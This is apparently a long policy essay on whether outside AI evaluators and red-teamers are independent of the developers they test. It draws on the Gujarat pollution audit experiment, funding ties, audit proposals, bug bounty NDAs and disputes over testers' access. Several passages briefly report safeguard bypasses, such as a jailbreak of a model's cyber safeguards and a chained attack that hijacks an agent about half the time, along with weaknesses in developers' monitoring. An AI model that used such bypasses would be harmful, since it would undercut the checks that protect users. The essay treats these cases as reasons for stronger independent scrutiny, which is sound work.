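With a strict developer, the tester does best by publishing the milder report. This may be more common in practice than silence, and it is harder to notice because readers who see a critical report have no reason to think there was a harsher one.

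This applies even to testers who aren't greedy. Most of the 100 might come from the hope of catching a more dangerous fault next year, and a tester who cares only about safety could sincerely decide that a lesser criticism isn't worth risking that. But the same argument will be just as persuasive next year, so the tester may keep staying quiet.

Working with several developers makes it easier for a tester to publish criticism. If a tester values access to each of four developers at 25, a 20% chance of losing one of them is an expected loss of only 5, which is small enough for the tester to publish. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. If the other three would also become wary of a harsh critic, the tester again risks losing the whole 100.

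A developer could end up with mild testers even if no tester held back criticism to keep their access. Some testers are blunter than others, and a company that invites the agreeable ones back slightly more often will gradually fill its programme with them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence about auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while an audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

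Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, which they reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed audit system and left the others to hire auditors as before.

Under the reform, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these repeat measurements earned more.

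Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Repeat measurements showed that 29% of audits in the unreformed group falsely reported readings as within the limit. The reform reduced these false reports by 80%, or 23 percentage points. The plants then polluted less, mainly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

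Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked for plants in both groups at the same time. These firms reported more truthfully about the plants in the reformed group. The reform therefore changed how individual firms behaved, as the invented example would predict, and did not just replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The researchers introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment achieved alone. Checking and rewards seem to have mattered too. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors working under the old system became more accurate after a recent repeat measurement. Duflo and colleagues argued that each part depended on the others. For example, an auditor on a higher fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings.

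Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor the regulator can choose a friendly one.

Duflo and colleagues also cited a study of credit ratings by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency took its fees from the companies it rated and the other from investors. The ratings differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

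### How far the experiment applies to AI

AI developers also choose who examines them, and the Gujarat experiment is good evidence that this can corrupt an audit even when the rules forbid false reports. But its figures don't apply to AI evaluations. Nobody has shown that 29% of those are false, and the worst Gujarat auditors seem to have been selling paperwork, which is much more serious than an AI evaluator changing "inadequate" to "incomplete".

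A central fund could replace the money the Gujarat auditors wanted from the plants, but it could not give AI evaluators access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records. Paying evaluators centrally would therefore leave much of the problem in place unless someone other than the developer also decided who got access.

Random assignment would be difficult too. In Gujarat, dozens of certified firms could all take a water sample, but a biosecurity group can't easily replace a group that studies deception in models. A public body could still assign evaluators at random where several had the right skills, or choose from a short list that the developer did not control.

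Checking the auditors would be harder still. A second team can repeat a pollution reading or rerun a test of an AI model and compare the results, but it can't measure whether a company's argument for safety is "adequate". Two honest reviewers might disagree about that, so their disagreement would be weak evidence that either had softened a report.

The Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so accurate reports to the regulator gave plants a reason to clean up. Most AI evaluators' reports go to the developer and the public, so honest reports might change AI companies' behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

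### Who pays AI evaluators?

Money is the most visible form of dependence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different companies' documents, and some received money from developers they helped evaluate. The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may well miss other payments.

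An evaluator can have a conflict of interest even if it isn't paid for the evaluation. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that an evaluator may also sell other services to the developer. The AEF-1 standard covers pay that depends on results and when an evaluator should step aside, but not every evaluator follows it.

METR and some other testers avoid developers' money by relying on donors, but much of the donors' money may soon come from the AI industry too. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy, has so far relied mostly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported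 that Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and that a new wave of giving will come mainly from Anthropic's and OpenAI's planned share sales. The technology site TNW argued that money for independent scrutiny of AI will therefore rise and fall with the value of AI companies.

A donation is a much weaker tie than a fee, because a donor can't usually cut off an evaluator's access to a model, and someone who gives money because they worry about AI may prefer a harsh report. Some critics suspect evaluators of the opposite bias. Curi (2026) noted in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people think advanced AI could be catastrophic. An evaluator could be too alarmed about AI in general and too gentle with the company that gives it access, and the two biases wouldn't necessarily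 cancel out.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it "operationally" either. That condition is difficult for an embedded assessor such as METR to meet, because METR couldn't finish the assessment if Anthropic ended its access. Anthropic may mean only that an evaluator should be able to survive as an organisation without access, which METR would.

SecureBio's position is closer to the invented example. According to a Reuters report published by Channel NewsAsia, Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after SecureBio had reviewed a chapter of Anthropic's risk report. For now, SecureBio needs approval to publish. It therefore has to judge Anthropic's work knowing that Anthropic will then decide whether to expand its role. Starting with a small task is sensible, and nothing suggests that Anthropic meant this as pressure. Anthropic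 could reduce doubt about the review by publishing its criteria for expanding SecureBio's role in advance and excluding the review's conclusions from them.

### Proposals for independent auditing

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues described this dependence in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026, before the embedded assessments began. They wrote that evaluators relied on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Developers could influence what evaluators examined, when they examined it and what they published, usually under confidential contracts. Readers often couldn't tell whether a negative finding had been softened or withheld.

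They proposed audits of a company's whole approach to safety and security, at four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first examples.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more confidential information and covers the company more broadly. They recommended it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
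- Level 3 would have the auditor take still less on trust. Neither the technology nor the organisations are ready for it.
- Level 4, also out of reach for now, would let the auditor rule out any serious deception by the company.

Each level gives outsiders better grounds for confidence, but it also makes access more valuable. If access is worth 200 instead of 100, even a 10% chance of losing it means an expected loss of 20, and the tester from the first example goes quiet again. Deeper audits therefore need stronger protection for the auditor's independence.

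Several of the paper's proposals would help. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People moving between auditing and industry would have to wait out a cooling-off period, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the company has another reason to be lenient. This rule has a drawback in a small field, where many of the people who understand these models have worked for the companies that build them.

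Brundage and colleagues were less definite about payment. They wanted urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They cited the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when an auditor earns most of its revenue from a few large clients. Their worry is well founded, because there are so few leading AI developers that any auditor that relied on their fees would be in the same position.

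The paper also proposed an accreditation scheme with different grades and specialities, and a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors. The body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. A government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The group also wanted AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of the quality of the audits, which would serve some of the same purpose as Gujarat's repeat measurements.

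Oversight would change the tester's calculation by making silence risky. Suppose the tester facing a 20% chance of removal also expects to lose 10 by hiding a serious finding, because the overseer might discover it. The tester still loses 5 overall by publishing, but that is now less than the loss from staying silent, so publishing becomes the better choice. The tester could still soften the report unless doing so carried a similar risk, and an overseer would find softening harder to punish than an outright omission.

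The American precedent is only partly encouraging. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that conflicts of interest persisted in accounting after the 2002 reforms. Duflo and colleagues noted that three former heads of the US financial regulator had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but that the reform left this out. Companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

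The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though not all contributors endorse every claim. Evaluators would gain business if audits became normal, but the rules on disclosure, cooling-off periods and oversight would restrict them, which makes their support for those rules more persuasive.

### Audit cards

A reader can allow for a conflict of interest only if the report mentions it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard summary to accompany an evaluation or form part of it. The card would state who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed the work. It would also explain, under the heading "integrity", how the auditors were chosen and paid.

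The group scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they gave such information, from 0 for nothing to 2 for comprehensive. Integrity had the lowest average, at 0.15. Only three reports scored above zero for integrity, all from developers (one from Cohere and two from Google). The reports by METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute scored zero for it.

These scores measure disclosure, so a zero doesn't mean that an evaluator had a conflict of interest. The reports are also old for this field, and METR has since said much more about its terms. But a short statement of who chose the evaluator, who paid and whether the two sides hoped to work together again would take very little effort to write. It would reveal few secrets, and developers could redact those. Such a statement wouldn't make evaluators more willing to criticise developers, though, and readers might trust a report too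 much because it disclosed a conflict.

### Evaluators who criticised developers anyway

Dependence on access doesn't silence everyone. METR criticised Anthropic in October and again in November, while METR staff were working inside the company. The November study, on the acceleration of Anthropic's research, alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation, according to an NPR story carried by MPR News. Apollo complained publicly about OpenAI's limits within weeks of announcing a four-month pilot.

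These cases are strong evidence that embedded evaluators can criticise their hosts. They are weaker evidence that evaluators hold nothing back, because nobody outside knows what METR or Apollo would have written if their access had not been at stake. METR has shown that it will attack a developer's reasoning, but it agreed with Anthropic that the current risk was low, so it hasn't had to test the relationship by declaring Anthropic's models too dangerous to use.

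METR's refusal of payment for its risk assessments also helps, because developers can't threaten to cut off the money for its salaries. But the 100 in the invented example was the value of access, and an evaluator with plenty of donors can want access as much as one that developers pay.

A better reply is that evaluators depend on their reputations. A developer gains little from the approval of an organisation known for approving everything, and donors have no reason to support such an organisation. For an evaluator whose main asset is its credibility, a candid report may be worth far more than 15. This probably explains much of METR's behaviour.

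Evidence from Gujarat also suggests a limit to this argument. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that some auditors did good work even under the old system, and suggested that these auditors survived by using their good name to shield selected clients from the regulator. Plants with better auditors received fewer costly penalties, and those auditors seemed to earn more, though the estimates were imprecise. A client benefits most from an auditor's reputation for honesty when the auditor makes an exception for that client. There is no evidence that any AI evaluator has done this, but an evaluator's good general record can't rule it out.

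The most important reply is that testers with access may still tell the public more than testers without it, even if they hold back some of their findings. Suppose an evaluator with deep access finds ten serious faults and publishes seven, while one without access finds three and publishes all of them. The public learns more from the first, unless the three unpublished faults are the worst. METR could hardly have measured the acceleration at Anthropic from outside. This is a good argument for accepting some dependence, but it is also a reason to keep supporting testers who have no access to lose, because they can at least speak bluntly about what is publicly visible.

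### Criticism that nobody published

In Gujarat, the researchers could catch a false report by going back to the factory and taking another sample. No similar check can reveal what an AI evaluator decided not to write. The evaluator may also have stayed silent for innocent reasons, such as finding nothing, doubting the evidence or having promised to keep it confidential.

Testers occasionally explain afterwards why they kept quiet. Nathan Labenz, for example, said he kept the phishing flaw from the public partly out of concern for his relationship with OpenAI. Other researchers have described similar fears in informal discussions. These accounts show that the incentive to stay quiet affects some people, but they come only from testers who eventually decided to talk, so they can't show how many people it affects or how strongly.

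No experiment like Gujarat's appears to have been run on AI evaluators. The evidence from auditing makes it likely that dependence on access has some effect on the questions evaluators choose and the words they use. But the evidence doesn't justify suspecting METR, Apollo or any other particular evaluator of hiding a grave danger.

Developers and evaluators could learn more without a large experiment. An evaluator could lodge its first full draft with an independent body before the developer saw it, and that body could later compare the draft with the published report. The comparison would show what changed under the developer's review, but not what the evaluator had already softened in the first draft. To look for that, a funder could ask a second team that wanted no further work from the developer to judge the same evidence separately. The developer would have to agree to give the second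 team access.

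## How can a broken relation be repaired?

Testers would have less reason to hold back criticism if they knew that a broken relation with a developer could be repaired. After a removal or a public dispute, the tester's access to the models, the tester's reputation, and the public's trust in the testing programme may all need repair, and they don't necessarily recover together. A company can quickly reopen an account without withdrawing what its managers have told people about the tester. It can also let in new evaluators and still fail to win much trust, as OpenAI did with its embedded assessors in November 2026.

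Quarrels between AI developers and outside testers go back only a few years, but computer security has had similar ones for decades. One of the best documented began in Las Vegas in 2005.

### Cisco and Michael Lynn

Michael Lynn, who worked for the security company Internet Security Systems (ISS), had worked out how an attacker could remotely run code on Cisco's internet routers. He planned to explain this at the Black Hat security conference in July 2005. ISS approved the talk but forbade it at a late stage, and Cisco sent temporary workers to cut his slides from the conference materials. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. His lawyer, Granick, wrote in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'* (2005) that he knew Cisco had already fixed the flaw but thought it had done far too little to persuade customers to install the fix.

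Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat the same day, alleging copyright infringement, misuse of trade secrets and breach of Lynn's NDA with ISS. The parties settled within 24 hours. Lynn and Black Hat agreed not to distribute the talk, the video or Cisco's code any further, and Lynn agreed to keep his other work at ISS private. Granick secured a clause that let Lynn keep discussing internet security using material he had obtained lawfully. Hours after the lawyers filed the settlement, FBI agents came to the conference to ask about the talk.

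In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), Cisco said it objected to how Lynn and Black Hat had released the information, not to the discovery of a flaw. Cisco and ISS had prepared an alternative talk that covered the flaw without Cisco's code, but the organisers would not allow it. The offer was reasonable in principle, though Granick, who admitted she was partisan, never saw the alternative. The lawsuit is harder to defend, because the audience had already heard everything. It could limit copies, but it was also likely to frighten other researchers.

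The settlement ended the lawsuit against Lynn but did not help his career. eWeek's *Cisco IOS Hacker Finds Work at Juniper* (2005) reported that many people expected him to have trouble finding work, but that Juniper Networks, Cisco's chief rival, hired him within about three months. That week, Cisco released a patch for the weakness he had demonstrated.

In August 2006, Cisco held an invitation-only party for people attending Black Hat, and one of its vice presidents said the company wanted researchers to know "we want to work with them". Michael Lynn was not on the guest list, but he got past the identity checks with some friends, who declared that "Cisco owes us a drink" (Messmer, 2006, *Juniper researcher Michael Lynn crashes Cisco party at Black Hat*). Cisco's staff took it in good humour. The company was trying to win back researchers in general, but there is no sign that it ever made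 amends to Lynn.

### What bug bounties changed

Jeff Moss, who ran Black Hat, spent more than three months dealing with lawyers before Cisco and ISS dropped their case against the conference. In *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward* (2005), Moss argued that companies should encourage outside research, publish a procedure for handling reports, and name the people to contact. He also wanted courts and lawmakers to clarify when researchers may legally reverse-engineer a product (take it apart to learn how it works). He warned that researchers would otherwise publish anonymously or without telling the company.

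Bug bounties later met several of these demands. Casey Ellis, who founded the bounty company Bugcrowd, recalled in Decipher's *Uprising in the Valley* that companies were receiving reports anyway, because "research is happening whether you invite it or not". Companies that published a bounty told researchers what they could test, where to send a report and how much they might earn. Many also thanked researchers by name, which helped those researchers find work.

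The US government ran its first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, from 18 April to 12 May 2016. The Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016) says the hackers had "legal consent" to use specific techniques against the department's websites. Without that consent, the same work could have led to prosecution. The first report arrived after 13 minutes, according to HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon*, and payments ranged from $100 to $15,000. Staff and contractors fixed the flaws almost as fast as the reports came in.

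*'Hack the Pentagon' program reveals 138 security flaws* (2016) reported that 1,410 people took part in a contest on five public Pentagon websites and found 138 flaws. The pilot cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers, or roughly $540 per flaw. Ash Carter, the defence secretary, said that hiring a firm for an audit would have cost more than $1 million. But Carter was promoting the programme, and an audit can examine internal systems and procedures that the contest couldn't. Still, the Pentagon got a lot of useful work from strangers once it had told them what was legal and whom to contact.

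AI developers could copy all of this for flaws in their models. It would help less with criticism of their safety programmes, since bug bounties don't pay hackers for reporting that a security department is badly run.

### When a bounty buys silence

A researcher who reports a flaw directly to a company can usually set a date for publication, but one who reports through a bug bounty may first have to accept a confidentiality agreement. In *Everything Old Is New Again*, a 2025 conference talk, the technology lawyer Albert pointed out that these agreements can forbid researchers ever to share their findings, even if the company never fixes the flaw. Albert called on platforms and companies to ban such agreements. Katie Moussouris, a former HackerOne policy chief who helped Microsoft and the Pentagon build their bounties, had already called what the platforms were doing a "perversion", according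 to an investigation quoted by Schneier in *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*.

*The Disclosure Gap*, by an anonymous researcher (binreaper, 2026), compares the terms of five bounty platforms as of March 2026. Only HackerOne gave researchers an explicit right to publish without the company's agreement. This right applied after 180 days if the company would not or could not set a timetable, and it did not cover every type of programme. Zerocopter required confidentiality for five years after the agreement ended, and the other three platforms set no time limit. Binreaper takes part in bounties on all five platforms and so has an interest in better terms, but anyone can check the quoted rules.

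Several of the platforms also forbid researchers from publishing reports that the company has rejected. This is very hard to justify. A company has little reason to keep a report secret if it thinks the report doesn't describe a real security problem, and it should fix the problem if the report is dangerous enough to hide.

An AI developer that replaced legal threats with a generous bounty and a permanent NDA would solve only part of the problem. Testers would get access and money, but the public would still not hear what they found.

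### How often have AI developers taken critics back?

No AI developer is known to have removed a tester over criticism and later given that person access to another unreleased model. OpenAI never dropped METR, so their continued work together isn't an example. Most documented cases of restored access involve ordinary accounts.

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j. Two days earlier, log4j had posted about taking control of their own Samsung television to see what data it collected. OpenAI's email gave only the label "Cyber Abuse" and an appeal button, according to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), and log4j lost about $500 in credit. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reported that, after an outcry, an OpenAI engineer said nobody should lose an account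 simply for reverse-engineering a device and that such blocks were largely accidental.

On 3 November, log4j posted an email in which OpenAI apologised, said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored it. The apology probably repaired log4j's reputation too, because log4j could show it to everyone. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) noted that the email did not mention reverse engineering or say whether the policy had changed. Other researchers therefore still didn't know how to avoid a similar ban. The case is also weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a critic, because log4j had been examining a television, not criticising the company.

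Amazon and Anthropic offer a better example of cooperation after a damaging finding. In June 2026, Amazon's security researchers found a way round Claude Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover software flaws an attacker might exploit. By Anthropic's account, their report led the US government to bar foreigners from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from all users days after launch (AP, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). The restrictions lasted about 18 days.

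Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 with a new filter for cyberattacks and began drafting its scale for grading jailbreaks with Amazon and other companies, according to Asia Today's *美, 앤트로픽 페이블·미토스 수출 통제 해제…18일 만에 서비스 재개*. Anthropic chose to work with Amazon even though few findings can have harmed a developer as much, or as quickly, as Amazon's had. But Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider, and there is no sign that the two had fallen out. An independent red-teamer who caused the same trouble would have much less bargaining power.

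### Written reasons and a chance to reply

A developer that wants to stop working with a tester could first send a written notice explaining which rule the tester broke, how and when, and allow perhaps a week for a reply before making a final decision. If the developer fears a leak, it could suspend access in the meantime. The notice prevents simple mistakes and gives the tester something definite to answer if rumours spread.

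No developer is known to have used such a procedure for a tester. The label in log4j's email was too vague to answer. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, said he got nothing in writing. OpenAI replied publicly that "a back and forth" about the dismissals would not be productive, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. But a developer can give someone notice privately without starting a public argument.

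Developers can't always give full reasons. A criminal who learns exactly which message gave them away will write the next one differently. This is a real problem with anonymous accounts but a small one with a red-teamer whose name and employer the company knows. A more likely failure is that the developer cites a minor breach, such as a missed deadline, when its real objection is to the criticism. A notice can't prevent this, but it commits the developer to one account of events, which someone else can compare with how the developer has treated other testers.

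### Appeal and readmission

A tester's appeal should go to someone outside the team whose work the tester has criticised. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let users appeal against a closed account but have announced no common time limit for decisions. Transluce's right to take a dispute to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is a better model for testers with contracts.

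Fame seems to help with account appeals. Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours* reported that Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, who created the popular agent platform OpenClaw, and restored his account within hours of his posting about it, without publishing a reason. By contrast, a cybersecurity recruiter wrote on OpenAI's user forum, in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, that OpenAI had sent a form reply saying it would consider no more appeals. The recruiter blamed the ban on having pasted candidates' CVs into ChatGPT. Nobody has verified this story. If it is true, a person who read the messages could have settled the matter in a few minutes.

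An appeal can also fail because the person hearing it relies on the people who made the decision. Nathan Labenz's complaint to an OpenAI director failed in much the same way.

If the tester wins, the developer should readmit them. For a customer, this means reopening their account. A red-teamer needs more, because a developer can put someone back on its list of testers and never invite them to test anything. The developer should therefore promise the red-teamer a place on the next comparable project, with the same kind of access as before. It should not ask for milder criticism in return. Accepting that condition would damage the tester's reputation, and readers would be right to trust their next report less.

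### Apologies and corrections

A company can repair its reputation with a public apology, but only if it says what it got wrong. In 2019, the researcher Vasily Kravets reported a flaw in Steam, the game store run by Valve. Valve rejected the report because it thought its bounty rules excluded that kind of flaw. By Kravets's account, he objected and Valve banned him from the bounty. Kravets, who had already published the first flaw, then published a second without reporting it privately. The Register's *Steam cleaned of zero-day security holes* (2019) reported that Valve then fixed both, blamed a misinterpretation of its rules and rewrote them.

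Valve said only that it was reviewing what to do about the ban. The same day, Kravets told a reporter that he had heard nothing from the company, according to MSPoweruser's *Valve admits it made a mistake by 'turning away' researcher*. There is no record that Valve readmitted him. Valve's correction helped other researchers and probably convinced them that Kravets had been right, but it did not restore his access. Kravets also bears some responsibility, because he published an unfixed flaw in anger and put Steam's users at risk as well as Valve.

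OpenAI made a more complete correction in May 2024. The company had made departing employees choose between signing a promise not to criticise it and losing shares they had already earned. After *Vox* reported this, OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers, said it would not cancel anyone's shares, and released former employees from the promise unless the company had made the same promise in return. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress the clause had caused, according to Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*. This case involved employees, but testers should also expect a company to change its terms as well as apologise.

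A public apology may not repair damage done in private. If a manager wrongly told a director or another developer that a tester was unreliable, the manager should correct this with the same people.

### Fixes that the critic can check

A developer can also invite the critic to check the fix. If the critic reported a jailbreak, they would try the original attack and some variations on the new version, because a model may learn to refuse one prompt and still answer a slightly different one. The two sides should agree beforehand how rarely an attack must succeed for the flaw to count as fixed, or they may never agree that it is. Criticism of a developer's safety programme takes longer to check. A critic who had called the monitoring too weak would need to see new records of what it caught and missed.

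Developers don't always let outside testers check their fixes and publish the results. If OpenAI had let METR and Redwood do this for the patches to its monitoring system, it might have gained more trust than it could from its own announcement.

If the two sides no longer trust each other, a neutral go-between such as a government institute could read confidential evidence from both, rerun the disputed test, and publish a short conclusion. No institute is known to have settled a dispute like this, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the skills. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, but it then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A mediator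 with less expertise might have stopped at the first conclusion and sided with the developer.

CAISI is not an ideal mediator, though. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, so it too depends on their cooperation. It is also part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the restrictions on Fable 5. A developer might hesitate to show its most damaging evidence to an office whose parent department can force a product off the market. The UK AI Security Institute, or a university centre like CERT/CC, might find it easier to get both sides to talk.

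### What a fair process would have asked of OpenAI and Labenz

Labenz's removal from the GPT-4 red team is the only such case with a detailed public account. The table below lists what each side could reasonably have done.

| Stage | OpenAI | Labenz |
|---|---|---|
| Labenz says he may have to tell someone outside the team | Remind him in writing what he must keep secret, and name a director or lawyer he can speak to | Ask for an introduction, and give OpenAI a few days to arrange it, before consulting friends |
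| OpenAI hears about his conversations | Suspend his access, say which conversations it objects to, and give him a week to reply | List whom he told and what he said, and ask them to keep it private |
| Somebody decides | Choose a person outside the red team, who hears both sides | Admit any broken rules, including the one on benchmarks, and hand over his screenshots |
| The two sides dispute the "-safety" version's failures | Run his prompts on that version while he watches | Withdraw the claim if the failures don't recur |
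| OpenAI announces the outcome | Give written reasons and, if it removes him, a date when he can apply again | Keep the model's abilities secret until launch, whatever the outcome |
| Afterwards | Tell the director the result, and correct anything the team got wrong about him | Correct his own account when new facts come to light |

Most of these steps need only an email or a call, so even a busy company could have managed them in about two weeks, and OpenAI still had months before the launch. The joint test might have been the most useful step, because it would have shown whether Labenz was right about the model, however careless he had been with secrets.

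By the tester's own account, a warning and readmission for the next model would have been enough, since his work on GPT-4 was almost finished. Removal would have been fair if he had refused to say whom he had told.

Labenz eventually carried out the last of his duties when he corrected his earlier account in November 2023. A critic who corrects the record is easier to readmit. A tester who has been removed, even unfairly, also still has a duty to keep legitimate secrets, because revealing the details of an unfixed flaw can hurt users who had no part in the dispute.

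### When the two sides should part

Sometimes it is better not to restore the tester's access. A developer could reasonably refuse to give another unreleased model to the artists who opened Sora to the public. Some testers can't accept any limit on what they publish, and they will do more good by examining released models from outside. Others may find better work. A year after his talk, Lynn was helping Juniper design its products and said he was enjoying it.

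A separation can still be fair. The tester returns the developer's confidential material and stops using the access it was given. The developer confirms in writing what the tester did and when, so that a future employer doesn't have to guess, and doesn't ask the tester to promise not to criticise it. By contrast, eWeek reported that Lynn promised in his settlement never to discuss the flaw or speak at Black Hat again, terms that protect the company's reputation more than its customers.

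The developer should also deal with the tester's unfinished work. It can give the tester's open reports and notes to another evaluator and let that evaluator publish what happened to the reports. Otherwise the developer could suppress an inconvenient finding by cutting off the tester who made it.
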